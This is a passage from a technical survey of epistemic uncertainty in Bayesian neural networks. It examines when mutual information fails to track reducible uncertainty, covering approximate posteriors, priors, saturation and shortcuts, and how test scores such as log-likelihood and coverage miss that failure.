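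The aleatoric estimate, expected entropy, was less reliable. The test images stayed the same, so the true randomness in their labels can't have changed, yet expected entropy in the CIFAR-10 ensemble fell from 0.71 to 0.05. Most of what the decomposition had classed as aleatoric disappeared with more data, so by the usual definition it was epistemic. Total uncertainty in this ensemble fell by 0.82, but the initial MI was only 0.23, little more than a quarter of the fall. For the Laplace approximation on MNIST, the initial MI of 0.77 slightly overestimated the actual fall of 0.68.

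Wimmer and colleagues present these results as evidence against the entropy measures. But with 1% of MNIST, the Laplace approximation gave an MI 44 times as high as the ensemble's, although both used the same formula. The measure alone can't produce such a difference, so much of the problem must come from the approximate posteriors. Wimmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of method affects the results considerably.

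Their remaining experiments fit this reading. When they shrank the MNIST images to about 3 × 3 pixels, the ensemble's expected entropy rose from 0.005 to 0.53, but its MI rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. They had expected a clearer rise in MI because the classes became harder to separate, but a low value is defensible, since a network with the full training set can learn that such blurred digits are ambiguous. They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose with both methods, but nearly all of the increase was in MI under the Laplace approximation, while the ensemble's increase was split between MI and expected entropy. Total uncertainty was about five times as high under the Laplace approximation.

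### The epistemic uncertainty hole

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found cases in which MI was lowest where it should have been highest. They first tested an ensemble of ten ResNet18 networks, a standard image-recognition design, trained on parts of CIFAR-10. MI fell as the training set grew beyond 1,000 images, but below that size it rose with more data. With these small training sets, MI was also about the same for images the ensemble classified correctly as for those it got wrong, so it was little use as a warning of errors.

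They then also varied network size, using simpler networks with two hidden layers. They computed MI from ensembles of ten networks and from Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes. On MNIST, MI fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell when they widened the hidden layers and kept the data fixed. On CIFAR-10, MI had no consistent trend with either data or width. They had expected MI to peak for wide networks trained on few images, but it dipped there instead, and they named this dip the epistemic uncertainty hole. For a given training set, the wide networks still tended to be more accurate than the narrow ones.

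The hole affected OOD detection. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the MNIST networks on pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers. Average MI was always higher on the clothing than on ordinary test digits, although the gap narrowed as the ensemble members got larger. On the house numbers, average MI was lower than on ordinary test photographs for wide networks trained on little data and for narrow networks trained on a lot of data. In both cases AUROC fell below 0.5, so flagging the images with the highest MI worked worse than flagging images at random. The hole explains why the wide networks failed, but Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for why the narrow ones did.

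They expect MI to grow with the network, on the idea that more weights can fit the data in more ways. But different weights can give the same predictions, and the d/(2n) rule doesn't hold in this setting. They also didn't compute an exact posterior, so their results show that MI from ensembles and dropout can collapse, but not whether the exact MI would.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) offers an explanation for the collapse in large models. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of m independent networks, the variance between members is only 1/m of the variance between single networks. MI between members therefore goes to zero as m grows, even though the networks inside each member disagree as much as before. The effect is clear in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Forests disagree less with one another when each contains more trees.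 A wide neural network may also act as an average over many smaller ones, though this is harder to demonstrate.

In later experiments, MI usually fell as training data grew, but not always. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured MI with dropout, ensembles, variational methods and sampling. They report that it follows a power law in the number of training examples, meaning a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Many of the fits use only four training sets, from 25% to 100% of the data, which is too narrow a range to establish a power law or to reveal a hole at small sizes. MI rose with more data when they combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. When they fine-tuned a language model on different amounts of data, uncertainty hardly changed, probably because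 the model had already seen so much text.

The effect of network size also depended on the method. Rosso and colleagues found that MI was higher in a network with 60.2 million weights than in one with 11.7 million under a variational method, but not under dropout. In larger vision transformers, another type of image network, MI fell under dropout. Rosso and colleagues suggest that extra weights often add redundant copies of the same function, which would explain why MI need not grow with network size.

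In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that disagreement declined slowly rather than collapsing suddenly. Across several families of public language models, a tenfold increase in size lowered disagreement by roughly 24% to 37%. To study the effect of data, they trained small models that predict text one character at a time. Disagreement changed little beyond about 25 bytes of training text per parameter.

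Some of the irregularity may come from learning itself. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measures a network's error directly, as the KL divergence of its predictions from known class probabilities, without relying on disagreement in an ensemble. This error fell as a power law in the amount of data, even after the total loss had levelled off. But on a reduced version of ImageNet, the error was artificially low for the smallest training sets and spiked between about 2,000 and 10,000 examples before falling steadily.

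### A case in which more training data never help

All of these experiments used approximate posteriors. Young constructed an example where the exact posterior can be worked out by hand, and MI still doesn't fall.

The input is either 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0. A hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At input 0, each label is a separate fair coin toss, independent of the hidden bit. At input 1, the label equals the hidden bit.

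The hidden bit determines the label at input 1, but examples at input 0 give no information about that bit. MI at input 1 therefore stays at 1 bit however many examples at input 0 are added to the training set. A single label at input 1 reveals the bit and brings MI there to zero.

Measured by MI, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, but more training data remove none of it, so under the usual definition it is not epistemic. If the only alternative is aleatoric, it must be that, yet no randomness would remain if one knew the true probabilities. Young concludes that one cannot both equate epistemic uncertainty with MI and define it as the part that vanishes with more training data.

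The natural defence is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young replies that the definition must then specify which data one may collect. A definition that allows any data is equivalent to MI, while one that allows only more examples from the original source conflicts with it. Young says few researchers would defend the second definition if asked, but many rely on it when they test whether an uncertainty estimate shrinks as the training set grows, or when they respond to high uncertainty by gathering more examples from the same source.

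The defence works for the concept and preserves the original use of MI. In Young's example, MI is zero at input 0 and 1 bit at input 1, so an active learner free to choose either input would request a label at input 1 and learn the hidden bit from that one label. But MI cannot be read as the amount of uncertainty that a larger version of the same dataset would remove. The example also shows why the 1/(2n) rule needs identifiability, since no number of labels at input 0 can identify the hidden bit.

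Real training sets seldom exclude a region so completely, but Young shows that nearly excluding one has almost the same effect. In a noisier version, the label at input 1 matches the hidden bit 90% of the time, and MI is 0.368 nats (0.531 bits). If one training example in a million has input 1, MI eventually falls to zero, but it stays above a quarter of its initial value until the training set reaches about 780,000 examples. Anyone plotting MI against sample size over a smaller range could easily mistake it for a constant.

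More data can even raise MI. Young considers two hypotheses about a function that agree for inputs between −3 and 3 but differ beyond that range. All the training inputs lie inside the range. MI between the choice of hypothesis and the outcome at input 4 rose from 0.0115 nats with two examples to 0.0145 with 32. The examples fit both hypotheses equally well, but they sharpen the predictions of both, which makes the two easier to tell apart at input 4. The rise is small and concerns only the choice of hypothesis, not everything unknown about the function.

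### When disagreement comes from the training procedure

In the noisy example, an ensemble that sampled faithfully from the posterior would have two equal groups, one predicting 0.9 at input 1 and the other 0.1. Its MI would be the correct 0.368 nats. Young shows that ordinary training does not necessarily produce such an ensemble.

In one experiment, eight small networks trained on a stream of simulated versions of the problem, each with a new hidden bit. The networks never saw the bit, so predicting 0.5 gave the lowest expected log-loss, and each network gradually learned to make that prediction. As their predictions converged, MI fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, although the networks had no more information about the bit than before. The correct value stayed the same throughout, and the final MI was about a thousandth of it.

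This setup resembles systems that learn from many simulated datasets in advance. An ordinary deep ensemble learns from one dataset, and there the danger is different. Young analyses a linear model with 60 weights and 20 examples. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, changes them only in directions that the examples constrain. In every other direction the weights keep their random starting values. If α is the scale of those starting values and τ is the scale of the prior, then

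ensemble variance = (α/τ)² × exact posterior variance

The ensemble gives the right variance only when the scale of its starting values, α, equals the prior's scale, τ. The variance is a hundred times too small if α is a tenth of τ, and a hundred times too large if α is ten times τ. Practitioners normally choose α to make training work well. Simulations with 256 ensemble members matched Young's formula for the ensemble variance with a median error of 1.9%. The formula won't hold exactly for practical networks, which are nonlinear and often stop training early, but it shows that disagreement far from the data can reflect the initialization alone.

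Jain and Bates measured how much of the disagreement among real networks comes from random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. They trained networks on many randomly reweighted versions of a dataset, with several seeds for each version, and split MI into a part due to the seeds and a part due to the reweighting. The reweighting part was about 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on a collection of news articles and 66% on a set of 900 skin-lesion images.

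They take this as support for deep ensembles, which vary only the seeds and so capture the larger part. But their proof that the combined estimate approaches the Bayesian MI assumes that training finds essentially the same solution every time, in which case the seeds would contribute almost nothing. The seeds' large contribution suggests that the networks did not meet the proof's conditions, so that contribution doesn't show that ensemble MI approximates the Bayesian value.

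### Errors that all the networks share

MI can also fall while the predictions stay wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, start from the standard division of expected error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the aleatoric part. Variance is how much predictions differ between trained networks, and bias is how far their average lies from the truth. Methods that compare sampled networks can detect only variance. But bias also comes from not knowing the right answer, and better data or a better model could reduce it, so Jiménez and colleagues count it as epistemic.

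Regularization makes the problem worse. Techniques such as weight decay and early stopping keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, which reduces variance but usually adds bias. The networks' predictions then differ less from one another, and their shared error grows. In regression, part of this error ends up in the aleatoric estimate, because a network that learns the noise variance estimates, on average, the true noise variance plus the squared error of its prediction. If there is no noise but the prediction is off by 0.3, the estimated noise variance is 0.09.

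Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on a curve that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left and is smooth with more noise on the right. They trained deep ensembles on 100 and then 500 examples. The variance among the members fell from 0.007 to 0.004, while the average bias fell from 0.147 to 0.100. When squared for comparison with the variance, the bias was about three times as large with 100 examples and more than twice as large with 500. On the left of the curve, the ensemble became more confident while its predictions remained systematically wrong.

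The ensembles, which varied only the random seeds and not the data, also missed much of the variance. To estimate the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance among these networks was 0.041 with 100 examples, of which the ensembles captured about a sixth, and 0.013 with 500, of which they captured about a third.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise divide the error of language-model ensembles into "visible" error, which pooling the members removes, and "invisible" error, which remains. Part of the invisible error is model uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the chosen class of models. As models grow, the invisible error shrinks faster than disagreement, so the visible share of the total error increases. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable the text really is.

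A Bayesian could object that an exact posterior already accounts for bias if the prior and the model are correct. The posterior variance then equals the expected squared distance between the average prediction and the truth, whatever the cause of the error. But in practice large neural networks have neither an exact posterior nor a correct model.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty, and checking for bias separately on held-out data. This is sensible advice for deep ensembles, but the bound can fail. In their experiment with 100 examples, the reported variance was 2.1 under HMC and 4.2 under the Laplace approximation, far above the 0.041 they found by retraining. They attribute such high values to a failure to learn the underlying function. In Young's linear model, initializing the weights at too large a scale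 can also inflate disagreement without limit, so a high value does not prove that much is left to learn.

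## Why can mutual information be low where there are no training data?

Mutual information (MI) is low near the training data because every plausible setting of the weights must fit the same examples. In a region without data, low MI must have another cause, because the data alone do not force the sampled networks to agree. The cause can be the approximate posterior, the prior, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, or a misleading cue that every sampled network relies on. The members of a large ensemble can also average away their differences, as in the collapse described in the previous section.

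### What independent weights rule out

In-between uncertainty is uncertainty at inputs that lie between separated clusters of training data. A network with one hidden layer can represent it only if its weights are correlated. A small example with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, shows why.

Suppose a network with one input x has three hidden units, which output ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). If their output weights are w, −2w and w, the function is shaped like a tent, with height w at x = 0 and zero below −1 and above 1. If w has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the function has a variance of 1 at x = 0 but zero variance at data points outside the tent. Above 1, the three units' contributions cancel because their weights vary together.

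If the three weights are independent, their contributions to the variance add and cannot cancel. At x = 0, only the first unit is active, with an output of 1. At x = 1, its output is 2, so it contributes four times as much variance. If the training data limit the variance at x = 1 to 0.01, the variance at x = 0 cannot exceed 0.0025.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a general version for mean-field variational inference (MFVI), with its independent Gaussian weights. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Let p and q be two inputs and r a point on the line segment between them. Then

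Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

if either of these conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- The segment crosses, at a right angle, the plane on which one of the input coordinates is zero, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are.

The proof splits the variance into two parts. The first comes from the output weights, with the first-layer weights held fixed. It is a sum of squared ReLUs, as in the example, and this sum is convex, so its value at r is no larger than the larger of its values at the endpoints p and q. The second part comes from uncertainty about the first-layer weights, which adds the variance of each hidden unit. On the lines that the theorem covers, each hidden unit has at least as much variance at one of the endpoints as at r. Adding these bounds gives the sum on the right-hand side.

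The limit is tighter for Monte Carlo dropout when dropout does not apply to the inputs, because the first-layer weights are then fixed and only the convex part remains. The variance anywhere on a line segment is therefore at most the larger of its values at the two endpoints.

These limits carry over to MI in regression. Suppose the noise is the same everywhere and the function variance at two data points is 0.01 of the noise variance. On the lines covered by the theorem, MFVI allows a function variance of at most 0.02 of the noise variance between them, so

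MI ≤ ½ log₂(1 + 0.02) ≈ 0.014 bits

The limit for dropout is 0.007 bits. The formula assumes that the function value has a Gaussian distribution, but no other distribution with the same variance gives a higher MI, so the limits also hold for non-Gaussian distributions. If the function variance in the gap under the exact posterior equals the noise variance, the correct MI is 0.5 bits, which is 35 times the limit for MFVI.

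Foong and colleagues point out that a better optimizer, regularizer or prior cannot remove these limits, because the limits follow only from the form of the approximate posterior. The theorem for MFVI also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussian weights, including the Laplace approximation without correlations between weights.

### Comparison with the limiting Gaussian process

The limits would be harmless if the exact posterior had no in-between uncertainty either. In Bayesian linear regression, for example, even the exact variance is convex. To check whether the exact posterior of a BNN has in-between uncertainty, Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and a Gaussian process as references. A BNN's predictions approach those of a Gaussian process for which exact inference is possible as its hidden layers get wider, if the prior variances of the weights shrink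 accordingly.

The test problem had two inputs and two clusters of data on opposite sides of the origin. HMC on a network with 50 hidden units gave almost the same result as the limiting Gaussian process, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. MFVI and dropout were as confident between the clusters as near the data. Since the model and the prior were the same, the approximation must have removed the uncertainty.

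They then divided the standard deviation under the Gaussian process by the one under each approximation, at 300 points along the line joining the clusters. Between the clusters, this ratio was often around 10 for MFVI and dropout. A standard deviation that is 10 times too small makes the variance 100 times too small, so a correct MI of 0.5 bits would appear as 0.007 bits.

Missing in-between uncertainty can also make active learning fail. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples from a 14-dimensional naval propulsion dataset and added 50 more. Each time, they chose the example with the highest predictive variance. With constant noise and Gaussian predictions, MI would give the same ranking. The table shows the resulting test errors for models with one hidden layer. A model that always predicts the average would have an error near 1.

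| Model | Error, random choice | Error, choice by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting Gaussian process | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| MFVI | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.69 |

MFVI chose too many examples from the outer clusters and none from those closest to the origin, which lie roughly between the others. With four hidden layers, it did about as well as random choice (0.31 against 0.32).

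### Do deeper networks solve the problem?

The theorem does not extend to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance over a bounded region, even with independent weights. For MFVI, they make the early layers almost deterministic, so that one unit in the second hidden layer follows the desired mean and another the desired standard deviation. The latter unit's output weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the unit adds random variation with the desired standard deviation at every input.

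In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) prove a stronger result under some technical conditions. It covers the whole predictive distribution, not only its mean and variance. They also list three limits of the one-layer theorem.

The theorem applies to regression outputs and to a classifier's logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, but not to the classification itself. Suppose a two-class network's logit averages about 6 at one data point and about −6 at the other, with a variance of 1 at each. The network is nearly certain of both labels, but the theorem allows a logit variance of 2 between the points. Where the average logit is zero, MI can then reach about 0.22 bits.

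The theorem also weakens as the number of input dimensions grows. For a point inside a box centred on the origin, it allows the variance to be as large as the sum of the variances at all the corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so even if the variance at each is only 1% of the noise variance, MI inside the box can reach 1.7 bits. The stricter limit still holds on a line through the origin with data at both ends, but such lines are rarer in high dimensions.

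The lines that the theorem covers depend on where the origin is and how the axes are oriented. In experiments, Foong and colleagues found the same overconfidence on other lines, between randomly placed clusters in five dimensions.

Both groups agree that deeper networks can express in-between uncertainty, but they disagree about whether training finds such a solution. MFVI maximizes the fit to the training data minus a penalty for moving the weight distribution away from the prior. The fit depends only on the training examples, so the penalty has a large influence in a gap, and it applies to the weights rather than the predictions. When Foong and colleagues started MFVI from a solution that already had the right mean and variance, further training removed the in-between uncertainty. In their other experiments, adding layers did not fix the overconfidence.

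Farquhar and colleagues got a better result with 1,500 points from a noisy sine wave, split into two clusters. A network with one hidden layer showed almost no extra uncertainty in the gap between the clusters, while one with three hidden layers showed a good deal, though still less than HMC. They meant only to show that such a result is possible. It came from a single training run, and they chose the balance between prior and data after trying a range of values. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) describes the result in the same way.

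Their other evidence does not test predictions in regions without training data. In networks with about 1,000 weights, the error from assuming independent weights fell sharply with depth, but they measured this error only on the weights around a single solution. On ImageNet, methods with independent weights were about as accurate as methods that model correlations, but the test images resembled the training images. Depth removes the mathematical obstacle, but there is little evidence that ordinary MFVI benefits from this in data-free regions.

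### When the prior leaves no room for doubt

An exact posterior can also have low MI away from the data. Suppose the model is a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, and only w is unknown. Every posterior sample then predicts f(0) = 0 because the prior excludes any other value, so MI at x = 0 is zero whether or not there are data nearby.

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) give a similar thought experiment in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* A model contains only two functions, which differ at every input, and one of them generated the data. Once the data rule out the other, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the training examples. This confidence is justified if the model contains the true function. But MI is calculated under the model's assumptions, so a low value cannot show whether they hold.

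Gaussian processes make the role of the prior easy to see. The posterior variance at an input is the prior variance there minus a reduction due to the training data. With the widely used radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere and the reduction fades with distance. For a prior variance of 1, a length scale ℓ and a single noiseless observation, the variance at distance d is

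1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

The posterior variance is zero at the observation, 0.63 of the prior variance at a distance of one length scale ℓ, and 0.98 of it at 2ℓ. Uncertainty therefore returns to its prior level away from the data, which is what people usually expect of a BNN.

The priors of common neural networks do not have this property. Henning and colleagues compared an RBF kernel with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network on two clusters of points in a plane, treating the task as regression so that inference was exact. The RBF kernel gave low uncertainty around the clusters and high uncertainty elsewhere. With the ReLU kernel, uncertainty followed the location of the data much less closely. This kernel's prior variance changes across the input space, and the similarity it assigns to two inputs does not seem to depend simply on the distance between them. HMC on finite networks gave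 similar results, so the approximation does not explain the difference.

A ReLU prior can produce higher uncertainty in the gap between clusters of data without making uncertainty rise steadily with distance from the data in every direction. This is compatible with the comparison by Foong and colleagues, in which the limiting Gaussian process of a ReLU network was less certain in the gap than at the data.

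Henning and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference does not automatically give good detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, though their experiments were low-dimensional. BNNs can still help in practice. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian scores with four from ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With at most 5,000 training examples, the Bayesian scores did better than their ordinary counterparts. This shows an advantage over a single network, but it does not show that uncertainty is high wherever data are missing.

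Choosing a better prior is difficult because people choose it for the weights but care about the functions those weights produce. Foong and colleagues note that even a standard Gaussian prior on every weight gives the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) avoids the problem by placing a Gaussian process prior directly on the functions.

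Another approach is to build distance into the prior. Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, use a Gaussian prior on the weights whose standard deviation at input x is

σ₀ + c · d(x)

Here σ₀ is the ordinary prior standard deviation, d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training example, and c is a positive constant that they tune after training. They measure distance between the inputs' representations in the network's last hidden layer. At the training examples this distance is zero, so training proceeds as usual. At a new input, they reuse the existing posterior samples but reweight them in the average, giving more weight to samples that the wider prior favours.

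The method has two weaknesses. If the network represents an unfamiliar input almost exactly as it represents a training example, the distance is near zero and the prior hardly widens. Also, reweighting the samples cannot create disagreement among them, so if they all make the same prediction at an input, MI there remains zero whatever the prior.

### When every sample is certain

In regression, small differences between sampled functions can grow with distance from the data, and mutual information grows with them. In classification, converting the outputs to probabilities stops this growth.

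Consider a two-class ReLU network and the inputs αx, which move away from the origin along a ray as α increases. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. Beyond some distance the ray stays in one region, so the logit becomes

z = aα + b

where a and b depend on the weights. The probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so it tends to 1 if a is positive and to 0 if a is negative. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove the equivalent for any number of classes. Along almost every ray, the probability of one class tends to 1, provided that no two classes have logits with the same linear part in a region. They consider this condition very mild.

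For a BNN, the argument applies to each posterior sample. Far enough out, every sample is certain of its answer, so each has an entropy near zero and so does the expected entropy. MI then equals the predictive entropy, which depends only on how the samples divide between the answers. If a share q of them favours "yes",

MI → −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

| Share of samples that agree | MI far from the data (bits) |
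|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 98% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0 |

If 98% of the samples agree on the class, MI levels off near 0.14 bits as the input moves farther from the training data. For example, suppose the logit at distance x is wx, where w is Gaussian with mean 2.05 and standard deviation 1, and is therefore positive in about 98% of samples. MI is 0.08 bits at x = 1, 0.13 at x = 10 and 0.14 at x = 100. If wx were instead the prediction of a regression model with a noise variance of 1, MI would be 0.5, 3.3 and 6.6 bits at the same distances.

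Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that MI from ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout approaches a fixed value as a single input feature grows. They assume that, in the region the input eventually reaches, every logit of each sampled network depends on every feature. Their plots for a simple two-dimensional problem show large areas of constant uncertainty extending outwards from the data. They conclude that such scores cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. The fixed value can be low, but it can also be high. If a network's samples split evenly between confident predictions of two classes, MI would be at its maximum of 1 bit. Uncertainty was also less uniform in the plots for an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse.

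The title of Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, seems to contradict this. They show, using a standard approximation, that with a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a two-class network, the confidence of the averaged prediction far from the data stays below a limit that is less than 1. It is enough to treat only the last layer this way. The limit is then

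1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), with t = ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of average weights and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If ‖μ‖ is as large as the corresponding standard deviation √λ, confidence cannot exceed 0.83. But if it is ten times as large, the limit is 0.9999999, which is of no practical use.

The result is consistent with the calculation above, because an averaged confidence of 0.98 is below 1 but still gives an MI of only 0.14 bits. Kristiadi and colleagues also show that a wider prior lowers this confidence under the Laplace approximation, but they warn that making the prior as wide as possible leaves the network underconfident near the training data too.

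MI can also be low when the individual networks are uncertain away from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that an RBF network, whose outputs fade to zero away from the training points, gives every class nearly the same probability there. This avoids overconfidence in a single network. But if every posterior sample behaves this way, MI is close to zero and the decomposition counts almost all of the uncertainty as aleatoric.

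The theorems do not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, so inputs cannot extend along a ray to infinity. Saturation can still occur at ordinary distances, since a logit of 7 already gives a probability above 0.999.

### When all the samples learn the same shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. If every posterior sample recognizes cows by the grass around them, they may all classify a horse in a meadow as a cow. MI will then be low because their predictions agree.

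Mutual information (MI) can be low where there are no training data even if the posterior is exact. Suppose the colour and the shape of a digit both predict its label perfectly during training. The data then cannot separate a rule based on colour from one based on shape, so the prior determines how plausible each rule is. If the prior gives 99% of the probability to the colour rule, MI is only 0.08 bits for a digit on which the two rules confidently predict different labels. Ordinary training can have a similar effect if every member of an ensemble learns the easier rule first.

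The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) grouped the digits 1 to 9 from MNIST into three classes and added a shortcut to the training images. In one version they coloured the whole image according to its class, and in another they added a single coloured pixel. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on zeros, which belong to none of the classes.

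The main finding was that, with a strong colour shortcut, the networks were almost certain of their answers but chose different ones, so MI was close to its maximum. Without any shortcut, MI varied widely from image to image. The networks may have disagreed because the test images had no added colour. They had learned little about shape, and the colour data gave them no common rule for classifying a digit without the cue.

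The networks began to agree more only when every training image had the coloured pixel, and this happened later in training. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann call this a sort of model collapse and acknowledge that shortcuts could occur without conflict if all the networks learned the same one. They did not test unfamiliar images that contained the cue, such as a red zero, on which networks that rely on colour should agree. The study therefore supports the idea that shortcuts change MI, but low MI from a shared shortcut remains mostly a theoretical possibility.

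### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result when one changes part of the calculation.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate posterior | Keep the model and prior, but use HMC or the limiting Gaussian process | MI rises |
| Prior | Keep the accurate inference method, but change the prior or the architecture | MI was low and now rises |
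| Saturation | Compare the samples' logits instead of their probabilities | The logits differ widely but favour the same class |
| Shared shortcut | Change only the suspected cue in the input | All the samples change their prediction together |

To find out whether saturation explains a low MI, it is best to check the logits first, because this requires no further training. If three samples of a two-class network have logits of 10, 40 and 90, all three give a probability above 0.9999 and MI is practically zero, even though the logits are far apart. If the logits are 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, the samples barely differ and saturation is not the explanation. With more than two classes, it is better to compare the differences between each sample's logits, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

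Checking for a shortcut takes only a few edited inputs, but the tester has to suspect the right cue. For example, recolouring a digit will not reveal that the networks rely on a single pixel in the corner.

Determining whether the approximation or the prior causes low mutual information usually requires Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a lot of computation and may not converge even in small networks. For this reason, Foong and colleagues ran it only on networks with one or two hidden layers. Tests on a small network can show that a method tends to lose uncertainty, but the small network's posterior may differ from that of the large network one wants to use.

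The causes can also reinforce each other, so that a modest error in the approximate posterior removes nearly all of a classifier's MI far from the data. In the saturation example, the logit was wx, where w had mean 2.05 and standard deviation 1, and MI far from the data was 0.14 bits. If an approximation halves the standard deviation, the share of samples that disagree with the majority falls from 2% to about 0.002%, and MI falls to 0.0004 bits. In regression, the same error would lower MI by at most 1 bit, however large the MI was initially.

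If MI stays low under accurate inference and several reasonable priors, and neither saturation nor a shortcut explains it, the predictions on which the samples agree may be correct. Checking this requires labels from the region itself.

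## Do prediction error and log-likelihood reveal missing uncertainty?

Researchers usually judge a BNN on held-out data, labelled examples kept out of training. For regression, the most common scores are squared error, log-likelihood and interval coverage. All three compare the network's predictions with observed outcomes rather than with the correct uncertainty, so a network can do well on them even if its MI is far too low in a region without training data.

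### What the scores measure

Let m(x) be the mean of the predictive distribution at input x. The mean squared error over N test examples is

MSE = (1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − m(xₙ))²

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between the mean prediction and the outcome, so it has the same units as the outcome. It depends on the posterior only through the mean prediction. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and two approximate posteriors both have a mean prediction of 2 at some input. The function value has a standard deviation of 0.1 under the narrow posterior and 2 under the wide one, so the mutual information is 0.03 bits and 2.04 bits, respectively. If the outcome is 2.3, the squared error is 0.09 under both posteriors.

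Test log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that the predictive distribution gives to the observed outcomes:

log-likelihood = (1/N) Σₙ ln p(yₙ | xₙ, D)

Higher is better. If the predictive distribution is Gaussian with mean m and variance V, an outcome y contributes, in nats,

−½ ln(2πV) − (y − m)² / (2V)

Widening the distribution lowers the first term but also reduces the penalty for errors in the second term. Log-likelihood therefore depends on the width of the prediction, which is why researchers often treat it as a test of uncertainty.

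Interval coverage is the share of test outcomes that fall inside the network's prediction intervals. 95% intervals should contain about 95% of the outcomes. Researchers usually report the average interval width as well, since wide enough intervals would contain every outcome.

The table shows these scores for two predictions with the same mean and a noise variance of 0.25. The narrow prediction has no function variance, so its predictive variance is 0.25. The wide prediction has a function variance of 1, so its predictive variance is 1.25.

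| Expected score | Narrow (MI = 0) | Wide (MI = 1.16 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, mean exactly right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log-likelihood, mean exactly right | −0.73 | −1.13 |
| Coverage of 95% interval, mean exactly right | 95% | almost 100% |
| Squared error, mean wrong by 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Log-likelihood, mean wrong by 1 | −2.73 | −1.53 |
| Coverage of 95% interval, mean wrong by 1 | 48% | 99% |

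### When the overconfident prediction scores higher

In a gap between clusters of data, the wide prediction may be the correct Bayesian answer. But if the mean prediction happens to be accurate there, the narrow prediction has a log-likelihood 0.40 nats higher and perfect coverage.

The narrow prediction has a higher log-likelihood than the wide one when the mean is within about 0.50 of the true function value. If the wide posterior is correct, the true value has a standard deviation of 1 around the mean, so this happens about 38% of the time. Averaged over all functions plausible under the posterior, the wide prediction scores 1.20 nats higher. No prediction has a higher expected log-likelihood than the true distribution, so log-likelihood favours the correct width in the long run.

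A dataset has only one true function, and errors at neighbouring inputs tend to be correlated. If the predictive mean is close to the truth in the middle of a gap in the training data, it is probably close on either side too, so a hundred test points in the gap may provide little more information than one.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, illustrate this with a line through the origin, y = ax plus noise. A 95% confidence interval for the slope a gives a band around the fitted line. If the interval contains the true slope, the band contains the whole true line, and otherwise it misses the true line everywhere except at the origin. On any one dataset, the band therefore covers all of the true line or essentially none of it, even if the method is perfectly calibrated over many datasets.

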